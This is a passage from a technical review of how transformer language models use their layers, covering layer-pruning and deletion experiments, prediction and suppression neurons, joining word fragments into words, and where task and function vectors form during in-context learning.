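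They did try to repair the 7B model by putting a small MLP in place of the missing layers and training on 50 billion tokens, about 300 times as many as Gromov and colleagues used on a model of the same size. The XSum score rose only to 4.9, a quarter of the original. This is the strongest evidence in either study against the idea that a pruned model can relearn lost abilities with little training, although the replacement had no attention sublayer and the low learning rate may have limited the recovery. It also shows why a loss close to the original after healing can't replace a test of writing.

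Men and colleagues found that deleting only the final layer of Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Deleting just that layer's MLP sublayer raised it almost as much, to 12.4, while deleting just its attention sublayer barely changed it (7.65). They suggest that the last MLP and the unembedding in effect form the token classifier together. The attention result supports this to some extent, since turning a finished vector into word scores shouldn't require information from other positions. But the role of one layer out of 32 can't explain why the nine layers below the top two were so easy to delete.

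### Small angles and large effects

Both methods assume that a layer matters little if it barely changes the direction of the residual stream. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail. They show that, for any set of labelled examples, one can build a transformer that answers them all correctly but gets every one wrong when the layer with the lowest score is removed.

In a simple example, a three-layer network has a stream of three numbers and outputs answer A if the first number is larger than the second, and answer B otherwise. The third number doesn't affect the output.

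| | Intact network | Without layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third number | (0, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 100) | (removed) |
| Layer 3 multiplies the first number by 101 and cancels the third | (101, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Answer | A | B |

Layer 2 turns the stream by only about 0.6 degrees because its contribution is small next to the large third number, while layers 1 and 3 each turn the stream by almost 90 degrees. But the answer depends entirely on layer 2, because layer 3 amplifies that small contribution.

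Real models show a milder version of this effect. Layer 16 of the 32-layer model OLMo has a very low cosine score, yet removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Over the middle 28 layers of three models, the correlation between the cosine score and the damage from removal had a magnitude of 0.46 for Pythia, 0.23 for Mistral and 0.15 for OLMo. The weak-update account holds only if small updates have small effects, and this evidence suggests that they often don't.

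The angle between a layer's input and output also doesn't reflect changes in length. A layer that doubled the stream's length without turning it would have a Block Influence of zero, but removing it would give every later contribution more weight. For example, a vector of length 5 is a quarter as long as a stream of length 20, but half as long as one of length 10. Chen and colleagues suggest this as one reason why Block Influence works better on some models than others. In their tests, Llama-2-7B degraded gradually as they removed its lowest-scoring layers, but Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed abruptly after a certain number. Gromov and colleagues and Men and colleagues both relied heavily on the Llama-2 family, which seems to suit the method unusually well.

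The location of the redundant layers also varies between architectures. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, compared the streams entering every pair of layers. The average cosine similarity is about 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.62 in Qwen3-8B, where similarity extends across much of the stack. Removing seven layers of Qwen3-8B by Block Influence raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to 231. Spreading the seven removals over several groups of similar layers raised it to only 22. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, tested two ways of choosing which layer to remove from the same model, and neither chose a late layer from the stack of 36. Layer 7 looked safest by similarity, and removing it raised perplexity by 9.6%. Layer 17 looked safest by a test that exchanges two layers and measures how much the output changes, and removing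 it raised perplexity by 2.5%.

The effect of removing layers also depends on which ability the search tries to preserve. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) used the same search procedure twice to choose seven layers to remove from Qwen3-8B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.7 to 15.6 when the search aimed to preserve next-token prediction, but to 541 when it aimed to preserve the model's preference for correct answers to common-sense questions. The second model still scored 86.4% on BoolQ, against 86.6% for the intact one. A model can evidently still choose between answers after its text prediction has severely degraded. But the removed layers were scattered through the stack, so this can happen without removing a late block, and the result doesn't identify the late layers as the decoder.

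### What remains entangled

The removals count most clearly against the broad decoding hypothesis, and the Llama-2-13B summaries are the best evidence against it. The narrower hypothesis that only the last few layers decode fits all the results here: the large angle of the final layer, the importance of its MLP, and the failure of the crude recipe before healing. It doesn't explain the layers below, and the main explanations for those are that their updates are weak or that they do computation MMLU doesn't require.

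GSM8K can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the pruned model could reach a wrong final answer either by miscalculating or by writing one unlikely token early on and continuing from there.

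## Deleting one layer at a time: the first and the last matter most

Lad and colleagues have the model predict only the next token of existing text, so its mistakes don't feed back into its input. They disturb only one layer, or one pair of adjacent layers, at a time and do no healing.

### Eight models with one layer missing

They tested four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion weights, 12 to 48 layers) and four Pythia models (410 million to 6.9 billion weights, 24 or 32 layers) on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They deleted one layer at a time, and in separate runs swapped each layer with its neighbour. They compared each altered model's predictions with the intact model's, using KL divergence and top-1 agreement.

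Deleting a single layer away from the two ends of the network left 72–95% of the model's top predictions unchanged. That is high for a network missing a whole layer, but it measures agreement one prediction at a time. At 95% agreement, the top token differs about once in 20 positions, and at 72% it differs more than once in four. Many of those changes would be harmless, but a long generated text would soon diverge from the original.

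Deleting the first layer severely damaged every model. The predictions spread thinly over the vocabulary instead of concentrating on one token, as they would if the network had almost no information about its input. Deleting a middle layer did little damage, but the damage rose again at the end of the stack. Scores on HellaSwag, ARC-Easy (school science questions) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) mostly followed the same pattern.

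Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one. A swap keeps both layers' contributions and changes only their order, so some of the work these layers do evidently doesn't depend much on order.

The models differed most when their last two layers were swapped. Some failed catastrophically, with the same thinly spread predictions, while the GPT-2 models largely kept their original predictions. Discussing a related measurement, Lad and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 changes more gradually with depth because it has more layers and because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The number of layers can't be the whole reason, since the smallest GPT-2 has 12, fewer than any of the Pythia models.

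### Conflicting results for the last layer

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports a deletion test on Pythia 6.9B, one of the same eight models. Replacing any single layer except the first with the identity caused a "nearly imperceptible" increase in perplexity on the Pile, even when the replaced layer was the last.

The difference between swapping and deleting layers may explain part of the disagreement. We can write x for the stream entering the second-to-last layer, f for that layer's function and g for the last layer's.

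| | What reaches the unembedding |
|---|---|
| Intact network | x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) |
| Last layer deleted | x + f(x) |
| Last two layers swapped | x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)) |

Suppose g makes a large change that puts the stream into the form the unembedding needs. Deleting g loses that change. Swapping f and g keeps a version of it, computed from a slightly wrong input, but f then runs on a stream unlike any it received in training, and no later layer can correct what f adds. A swap could therefore do more damage than a deletion, so a catastrophic result from a swap doesn't show that the last layer is indispensable.

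The measured effect of deleting a layer also depends on the metric. Suppose the last layer only makes the model more confident, so that the three leading tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 with it, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 without it. The top token is the same, so top-1 agreement is perfect, but the KL divergence is 0.33. Loss should roughly agree with KL divergence here, because the average rise in loss equals the KL divergence if the intact model's probabilities match how often each token comes next.

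When Men and colleagues deleted Llama-2-7B's final layer, loss rose from about 2.0 to 2.6, a serious drop in quality for a language model. Deleting the first layer of a large model can push perplexity above 10,000, which is a loss of more than 9.2. On a chart tall enough to show that result, the 0.6 rise from deleting the final layer looks minor. So the first layer can be the only one whose removal destroys the model, and the last can still matter more than the layers just below it. How much more seems to depend on the model.

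### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues take the uneven damage as a sign that the network works in stages.

| Stage | Rough position | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Combine nearby tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Build up features of meaning that depend on context |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Turn those features into candidate next tokens |
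| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove unlikely candidates and settle the probabilities |

The evidence also includes models from the Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, bringing the total to 16, none with more than 6.9 billion parameters.

Attention in the early layers falls mostly on the tokens just before the current one and becomes less local with depth, which is consistent with a stage that assembles words from fragments. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* traces that assembly in Llama-2-7B to layer 1. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding because it converts vectors from their form in the embedding matrix to the form that all later layers use. Without it, every later layer receives a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

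For the second stage, they trained probes, simple linear classifiers that use a layer's vectors to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in one about a river and one about a robbery. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle of the network and then declined. At the same depths, the logit lens showed probability still spread over many possible next tokens. The network apparently represents a word's meaning well before its prediction of the next token narrows.

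This evidence favours the decoding hypothesis most, but it supports less than it seems to. The probe identifies the meaning of a word in the input. A network can encode which kind of bank a sentence is about before it has done any of the work of answering a question about it. The decline after the midpoint shows that the meaning is harder to extract with a linear classifier, but the network may still retain it.

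### Neurons that raise and lower words

The evidence for the last two stages comes mainly from single neurons in the MLP sublayers. When such a neuron is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding gives the neuron's direct effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. For most neurons these effects are unremarkable. A prediction neuron has a very uneven set of effects, strongly raising a small group of tokens and barely touching the rest. A suppression neuron strongly lowers a small group. (In statistical terms, both distributions have high kurtosis, with positive skew for prediction neurons and negative skew for suppression neurons.)

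Prediction neurons begin to appear around the network's midpoint and are most common at about 85% of its depth. Over the last tenth, their number falls and suppression neurons come to outnumber them. The model's provisional prediction, as read by the logit lens, approaches its final prediction fastest where prediction neurons are becoming common.

To see whether these neurons work together, Lad and colleagues chose 32 of them in GPT-2 XL and trained probes on their activity to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own top prediction. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. The probes have an easier task than the model, since they are trained to answer one yes-or-no question while the model has to choose among some 50,000 tokens.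 But the advantage of groups over single neurons suggests that the evidence for a word is spread over many neurons.

To study the sharpening stage, they ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row (5-5-6-6-7-7 and so on). Repeating a block in the second half of the model made its predictions more confident than the unmodified model's. Repeating layers at 80–90% of depth also improved benchmark scores, which they attribute to clearer predictions.

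That explanation is incomplete. If sharpening means multiplying all the logits by the same factor, it can't change which token ranks first, so it can't turn a wrong next word into a right one. It could still change scores on HellaSwag, which depend on the probabilities of whole phrases. Any gain beyond that would mean that the repeated layers also correct some predictions, which would support the late-computation account.

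The method is also biased toward finding prediction neurons in late layers, because it measures only a neuron's direct effect on the logits. An early neuron that makes a word more likely by influencing later layers won't count as a prediction neuron, however important it is. The method would therefore find some concentration of prediction neurons near the output in almost any network.

Prediction and suppression neurons are a minority even near the output. The best Phi models have nearly 15% prediction and 25% suppression neurons per layer. Lad and colleagues estimate that this is five to eight times the density in GPT-2, so the two kinds together make up less than a tenth of a GPT-2 layer's neurons. These counts show that conversion into words happens in late layers, but not that it is mainly what those layers do.

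Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may share a layer, and that the averages can hide differences in how tokens are processed. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) separates features from predictions less sharply. It describes early layers as already guessing common tokens, which later layers replace as they use more of the context. On that view, some prediction happens from the start, and it finishes at an earlier layer for function words such as "the" than for facts.

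### Running layers in the wrong order

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on Llama-2-7B, again without retraining. The model still performed fairly well on LAMBADA when a single layer was skipped or switched, unless that layer was one of the first few or last few.

They then measured how similar the residual stream's direction is at every pair of depths. The layers fell into a beginning group, a large middle group and an ending group. The ending group has two layers in Llama-2-7B. In the Pythia family it has one at every size from 14 million to 12 billion weights, while the rest of the stack grows.

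If the ending group is the decoder, the decoder doesn't grow with the model. This fits the narrow version of the decoding hypothesis but counts against the broad one, in which conversion takes up a third or half of any network. A change of direction is only indirect evidence of a change in function, though, and one large update in the last layer would be enough to set that layer apart.

A distinct last layer would also help explain the catastrophic swaps. The deletion and swapping experiment tested only GPT-2 and Pythia models, and Sun and colleagues found Pythia-6.9B less robust than Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B, especially to changes in layer order.

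Their larger interventions bear on why so many layers can be deleted with little harm. They took a span of middle layers and skipped it, ran its layers in reverse order, shuffled them, or replaced each one with a copy of the centre layer. Replacing the layers with copies did by far the most harm, skipping the span did much less, and reversing or shuffling the layers did less still.

Copies of one layer were not a good substitute for its neighbours, which suggests that neighbouring layers don't all do the same job. Lad and colleagues found something related when they swapped layers. In the second half of the network, an MLP moved by one place still adds much the same vector, and that vector is nearly at right angles to what its neighbours add. So late layers can be deleted one at a time with little effect, even though their MLPs don't duplicate each other.

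Changing the order of the layers hurt performance on mathematics more than on other tasks. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the model ran layers 14 to 18 of 32 in parallel on the same input and averaged the results. Asked for the cost of several sets of clothes, it set up the right calculation but worked out 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. One example proves little, but it fits the idea that arithmetic needs several steps in sequence within a single pass. It also suggests that those steps happen in the middle layers, not in the late layers that people usually prune.

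### Counting the later layers is not enough

Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, put the propagation account into a formula. If a layer's contribution is small, the loss caused by removing it is approximately the average of

g · (I + J(L−1)) ⋯ (I + J(l+1)) · f(x(l))

The term f(x(l)) is what layer l adds to the stream. Each J is a matrix describing how a later layer's output responds to a small change in its input, and the identity matrix I represents the part of the change that passes through unchanged. Moving the final residual vector in the direction of g would lower the loss fastest. The expression has L − 1 brackets for the first layer and none for the last.

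Abbes and colleagues note that the bracketed terms can also shrink or cancel a change, so the formula doesn't guarantee that early layers matter most. They still expect a bias in that direction.

They tested ten Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights by bypassing one layer at a time and recording the rise in loss on ten tasks. The first layer still dominates in these newer models, accounting for 32% to 94% of the total rise in loss across all layers, and 62% on average. In Qwen3-8B its share was 60%, which leaves an average of about 1.1% for each of the other 35 layers.

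Such a steep drop is hard to explain by propagation. In a 36-layer model, the first layer has 35 layers after it and the second has 34. Removing one bracket from the formula can't make a typical layer fifty times less important, unless the layer it represents transforms the signal drastically. The first layer's own contribution must be exceptional, as it would be if the layer were an extension of the embedding.

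Abbes and colleagues also ran the test on Mamba, a family of language models that replaces attention with a running memory of the text. Mamba's layers add to a residual stream too, so removing the first one also changes the input of all the others. But in Mamba the first layer accounted for only 19% of the damage on average, and 7% in the largest model. Being at the bottom of the stack therefore doesn't by itself explain why removing a transformer's first layer does so much damage. Mamba differs from a transformer in other ways too, so we can't tell from this comparison exactly what makes a transformer's first layer special.

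Their proof that early layers must account for much of the damage in a transformer gives only a weak guarantee. It shows only that the first half of the network accounts for at least κ / (κ + L(1 + β)^L) of the total, where L is the number of layers, κ is how many times larger the first layer's output is than any other's, and β limits how strongly each layer responds to a change. With 32 layers, κ = 10 and β = 0.1, the guaranteed share is about 1.5%. The proof also assumes that the first layer's contribution is unusually large, and they support this assumption with the 62% figure, which is what needs explaining.

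If propagation through later layers explained the damage from removing a layer, the damage should decline steadily with depth after the first layer. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* reports the opposite for two 80-layer models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. Removing the first layers pushed perplexity on web text above 10,000, but after those, the damage from removing a layer increased with depth. The paper concludes that shallow layers are more redundant than deep ones. Since later layers have fewer layers after them to disturb, the increase must reflect their own contributions.

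How damage varies with depth depends on the measure. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) removed single layers from Llama-3.2-3B and tested it on words with more than one meaning. The damage to its predictions was total for early layers, 35–38% for middle layers and about 5% for late ones. This looks like errors propagating through the later layers, although some of the decline in damage came in sudden steps at particular depths.

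The decoding hypothesis could be consistent with both slopes. If the network determines by its middle layers which meaning applies, removing later layers shouldn't disturb that distinction much, but it could still distort the exact probabilities that perplexity measures. However, the two studies used models of very different sizes, and nobody has shown both slopes in the same network.

When models generate open-ended text, the damage from removing a layer varies irregularly with depth. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and had them solve maths problems, write code and summarise articles. Performance dropped sharply at different depths in different models and tasks, and some early layers of Qwen-2.5-7B were among the safest to remove. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) found the worst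 damage about a third of the way up a very small model, but replaced each layer's weights with the average of its neighbours' instead of deleting the layer.

### A decoder with no indispensable part

Decoding predicts the rise in damage when layers at the end of the network are deleted, which propagation can't explain. But decoding doesn't by itself explain the results for the layers just before the end. Prediction neurons are most common at about 85% of depth, so if they do the decoding, deleting layers around there should do a lot of damage. In Lad and colleagues' models, it mostly did little.

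Lad and colleagues' answer is "ensembling", in which many layers contribute to the same prediction. Suppose each of 12 late layers raises the logit of the right token by 0.25 relative to its closest rival. Together they give it a lead of 3, which makes it 20 times as likely as the rival. Removing any one of the 12 cuts the lead to 2.75, and the right token is still almost 16 times as likely. Removing all 12 leaves a tie. Every layer in this example is a decoder, yet deleting them one at a time would make each look nearly dispensable.

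The decoding hypothesis survives if no single late layer is necessary for decoding, but then the small effect of deleting one late layer isn't evidence for or against it. The same is true of the other accounts, because a computation that several layers share would survive the loss of one layer just as well. Removing many late layers together is a better test, and the result depends on which layers are removed. The example predicts the failure that Gromov and colleagues saw before healing when they removed layers just below the final one, though the mismatch at the cut could explain some of that failure.

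The evidence for the weak-update account is mixed. In all 16 models, the MLP outputs grow with depth and are largest near the end. Late layers are therefore not weak in absolute terms, and the account holds only if the stream grows even more. It can explain why removing the last layer does so much damage if that layer's update is large relative to the stream, as the wide angles that Gromov and colleagues measured suggest.

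Fine-tuning gives another reason not to assume that a layer is unimportant because deleting it does little harm. In the models with up to 14 billion weights, Abbes and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a new task changes the late layers most, while deletion does the most harm in the early ones. They suggest that changing late layers can affect the output directly without disturbing earlier computation. Late layers would then be a natural place to adjust how a model words its answers, but equally so for anything else that affects the next token.

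## What the early layers build: words from tokens, then a representation of the task

Deleting a transformer's first layer does a lot of damage, which the number of layers above it can't explain. The usual explanation is that early layers build the representation of the input and the task, but a damaged model might have lost its representation of only one of them.

### How the pieces of a word come together

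*Inside the LLM Word Factory* examines detokenization, the joining of word fragments. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer stores "table" as a single token, but an experimenter can also feed it in as "ta" and "ble". The model's representation of the whole word then serves as the target for its representation of the pieces. The study measures success by the cosine similarity between the two versions' residual vectors at layer 30 of 32, counting from zero.

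How well the model combines tokens into a word depends heavily on how the word is split. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts much the same next words as it does for the whole word. When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" or "iet", apparently because it processes the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Splits in the top fifth by similarity gave the same top prediction as the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the bottom fifth.

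The study uses activation patching to locate the mechanism, copying one component's output from one run into another and letting the second run finish normally. The model still handles "poor" correctly when it is split into "po" and "or", but fails when "error" is split into "err" and "or". Both words end in the same token, so any difference at that position must have come from the token before it, through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from the "poor" run into the "error" run closed 53% of the gap between failure and success, more than patching any other single component did. Most of this effect came from three of the layer's 32 heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention sublayer.

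Other pairs share their first token, as "folder" and "food" do when the tokenizer splits both after "fo". For these, copying layer 1's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying its MLP output closed 53%. So attention passes along a signal that depends on the preceding token, and the MLP combines that signal with the current token.

All twelve models in the study go through the same two steps within the first 6–30% of their layers. Models with rotary position encoding, which tells attention how far apart two tokens are, take one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for every absolute position take five to ten. Longer words also take more layers. In Llama-2-7B, two-token words are mostly complete by layer 2 and six-token words by layer 6.

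A probe that reads a single direction in Llama-2-7B's layer-2 residual stream can already predict whether the model will combine a split word's tokens into a representation of the word. Its AU-ROC is 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. AU-ROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance across all splits, because the study compared only the best and worst fifths. Across the twelve models, AU-ROC ranges from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

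Detokenization explains only part of the first layer's importance. Most common words are single tokens and need no joining. In Llama-2-7B, the main transfer between tokens happens in the second layer, not the first. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, the joining isn't mostly complete until layer 7, yet removing the first layer harms GPT-2 models just as much. That layer must therefore do something else too, perhaps converting embeddings, as Lad and colleagues proposed, and removing it deprives later layers of the input they need in either case.

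Sentence-level meaning takes longer to build. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated how many independent quantities are needed to describe how a layer's vectors vary. In four of their five models, all with 32 layers, this number rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. Shuffling the words removed the peak. Probes for grammar and meaning did poorly in the layers before the peak and fairly well from the peak onward.

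The fifth model, OPT-6.7B, peaked much later, between about layers 17 and 23. It is also the last of the twelve models to join tokens into words, doing so by layer 10, compared with layer 3 for Pythia-6.9B. We would expect this if models have to form complete words before they can work on meaning, although one model isn't much evidence.

### A task in a single vector

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the model answers "Yellow". Because only the examples specify the task, researchers can use such prompts to test whether the model forms a representation of it.

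Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tried to transfer a task from one run to another. They gave the model examples of the task followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the residual vector at the last arrow after some layer L. In a second run, they gave the model only "Corn →", with no examples, replaced the arrow's vector at layer L with the saved one, and ran the remaining layers. The dummy query matters because a vector saved from a run with the examples and "Corn →" might already contain the answer, "Yellow".

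They did this for 18 tasks with one-token answers, including translation, verb forms and capital cities, in seven LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. With the best choice of L, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the vector, they reached 10–20%. LLaMA-13B named the right capital 84% of the time with the vector, 86% with the examples and 17% with neither.

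The inserted vector can even override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed verbs changing to the past tense but the vector came from a task that adds "-ing", the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Accuracy was highest when L was an intermediate layer. If L is too low, the arrow's vector doesn't yet contain the task from the examples. If L is too high, the vector may already be turning into an answer about plums, and too few layers remain to apply the task to corn. At the best L, therefore, the task is present but much of the work on the answer remains. This fits poorly with the broad decoding hypothesis if that hypothesis means the answer is ready by the middle of the network. At that depth, the arrow's vector looks more like an instruction than an answer.

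Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network that supply this instruction. They first ran a model on proper examples and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. Next, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the proper prompts. A head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

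p(right answer, head replaced) − p(right answer, head untouched)

averaged over prompts and tasks. In GPT-J, the ten heads with the highest scores sit mostly in the early-middle layers. The sum of their average outputs for a task is its function vector. Todd and colleagues add this vector to the residual stream instead of overwriting anything. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model gets right when it has ten proper examples.

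| Model | Vector added at | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | layer 9 of 28 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | layer 15 of 44 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | layer 26 of 80 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The antonym vector also works in ordinary prose. GPT-J continued sentences of the form "The word x means" with an antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

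A function vector encodes more than a list of likely answers. Todd and colleagues applied the unembedding to each vector, noted the 100 tokens it favoured most, and built a new vector that favoured the same tokens to the same degree. On the antonym task, accuracy was 48.2% with the original vector and 4.8% with the new one. The original must contain something that later layers use and that the unembedding doesn't show directly.

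### The depth at which the examples stop mattering

Moving vectors between runs shows where a task representation can work. In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (2024), Sia, Mueller and Duh instead measure up to which layer the model needs to attend to the examples. They block all attention to the examples from a chosen layer upward, then repeat the test with a higher starting layer each time. If the model still performs the task, the tokens it can still attend to must already contain whatever it needed from the examples.

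The main task is translation between English and French, with five examples per prompt and only the neutral labels "Q:" and "A:". Blocking attention to the examples from a low layer onward leaves performance near zero. Performance climbs steeply as the starting layer moves through a few layers near the middle, and blocking attention above those layers hardly matters. Performance levels off around layers 13 to 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 15 to 20 of 30 in BLOOM-3B and 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. The number of examples, varied only in GPT-Neo and BLOOM, made little difference to this depth.

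As a control, they also hid the sentence to be translated. The models needed access to that sentence through more layers, so the plateau isn't simply the point at which attention stops being useful.

GPT-Neo is the exception, because it still gains from the examples more than three quarters of the way up its layers, where the model should be working on wording under the broad decoding hypothesis. Sia and colleagues could not explain the differences between models by size or architecture.

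### What later studies changed

Work from 2025 and 2026 largely confirms that task representations are in the middle layers. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) repeated the transfer experiment on Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights and again found that middle layers worked best. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) report that task representations concentrate in a mid-depth band across 12 pretrained models. They also object, with some justification, that researchers define task vectors in different ways and sometimes reach contradictory results.

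Li and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify the task at tokens throughout the prompt, but a vector that would make another run perform the task appeared only at certain tokens, chiefly the colon just before an answer. The probe result is much weaker evidence of a task representation, because a probe could succeed just by detecting that the prompt is full of country names, whereas the vector contains something the later layers can act on.

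The method also works poorly on two tasks that involve counting the colours or fruits in a short list. The models became more accurate with more examples, but the vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs a running state that one vector doesn't capture. The findings of *Function Vectors* and its successors may therefore apply only to tasks that the model can represent compactly.

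There may be more than one such task representation. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds a second kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, produced by heads that are largely different from the function-vector heads.

Another qualification is that the model already knows most of these tasks. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates recognising a familiar task from learning a new pairing of inputs and labels, and finds that only the second improves with model size and more examples. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) traces the two to different attention heads. Recognition heads move the residual stream towards a set of directions associated with the task, and learning heads turn it within that set towards the correct label. Sia and colleagues make clear that the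 depths they measured are for recognition only.

Researchers disagree about what the layers above the task vector do with it. Todd and colleagues found that a function vector has almost no effect when they add it in late layers, and inferred that it normally triggers nonlinear computation there. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) trains task vectors instead of extracting them, and finds a simpler process in which later layers rotate vectors inserted in early layers towards the unembedding directions of task-related labels. A fitted linear map can replace all the layers above the insertion point and reproduce the vector's effect almost perfectly, except at a few layers.

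If a single matrix can reproduce what the upper layers do to the task vector, those layers look more like a converter, at least in that respect. But raising the scores of all the labels that belong to a task is easier than choosing the right one for a particular input, and that choice may require the nonlinear computation. The trained vectors also show that a task vector can work when inserted in an early layer, but not that the model forms one that early by itself.

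Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, divide the process into one function that infers the answer and another that puts it into words. This division is close to the decoding hypothesis. They locate such functions in specific layers of models as large as Llama-3.1-70B.

### A lost input or a lost task

The lowest estimate from these methods places the finished task representation about a third of the way through the model, and most place it nearer the middle. Deleting the first or second layer can't remove a representation that forms ten layers later, but it can damage the information used to form it.

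Lad and colleagues' deletion experiments support the same conclusion. Their models were predicting ordinary text, with no examples or special task in the prompt, so losing a task representation can't explain why performance collapsed without the first layer. Most of that damage must come from later layers losing the input they need.

Damage to the task representation should instead come from deletions near the middle and show up mainly when the prompt has to convey what to do. In an earlier version of their paper, *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, Sia and colleagues removed the attention sublayer from one layer at a time while the model translated. Performance dipped around layers 15 to 18 of 32 in LLaMA-7B and much more severely around layers 10 to 15 in GPT-Neo. Removing attention from a single layer near the top made little difference, even though the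 model had to write whole sentences. On ordinary text, however, Lad and colleagues found that middle layers were among the safest to delete. The two experiments used different models and removed different things, but together they suggest that a model can lose the task while keeping most of its general language ability.

If "early" includes the whole lower half of the network, however, the early layers also do some work on the task. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced how information moves between positions in Gemma-2 2B. In the lower half, the model builds a representation of each example, partly by drawing on the examples before it. Attention in the middle and upper layers then combines these into a representation of the task. When they blocked the exchange between examples and left only the combining step, the model kept at least 85% of its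 accuracy on three of the five tasks, but fell below 60% on capitalising words and naming capital cities.

The gathering step may be simple. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is just a linear combination of the examples before it. If so, much of the difficult work would happen in earlier layers, where the model represents the individual examples. The claim that early layers build a representation of the task would then be wrong for the first layer or two but partly right for the first third or half of the layers.

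### An experiment that would separate the two

A direct test would delete an early layer, restore the model's word representations, and check whether the task vector still forms. It is hard to restore these representations without also restoring information about the task. Copying the whole residual stream from an intact run wouldn't work, because it would completely undo the deletion.

The additive design offers a way around this. Run each word of the prompt through the intact model alone, with no other words present, and record what layer l adds to the stream. Call this f(word alone). In the damaged model, add that recorded term where the layer used to be:

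x(l+1) = x(l) + f(word alone)

The recorded term includes whatever layer l does to join that word's tokens, but it can't include anything learned from the other examples. In models that learn a vector for each absolute position, the isolated run would have to keep the word at its original position.

The experimenter would then save the vector at the last arrow in a middle layer and insert it into the *intact* model, which sees only a new query. Because this second run uses the intact model, the deletion affects only how the vector forms, not how later layers use it. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) supplies a sensible criterion: a task vector has formed if the model is nearly as accurate with it as with the examples, and more accurate than with neither.

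Suppose the model is LLaMA-13B, the task is naming capitals, and deleting the layer destroys the vector completely. For this model and task, Hendel and colleagues measured 84% accuracy with the vector and 17% without it.

| Run that supplies the vector | Expected accuracy if the model lost only its words | Expected accuracy if the layer also works on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 84% | 84% |
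| Layer deleted | 17% | 17% |
| Layer deleted, each word's own term added | close to 84% | well below 84% |
| Layer deleted, an unrelated word's term added | close to 17% | close to 17% |

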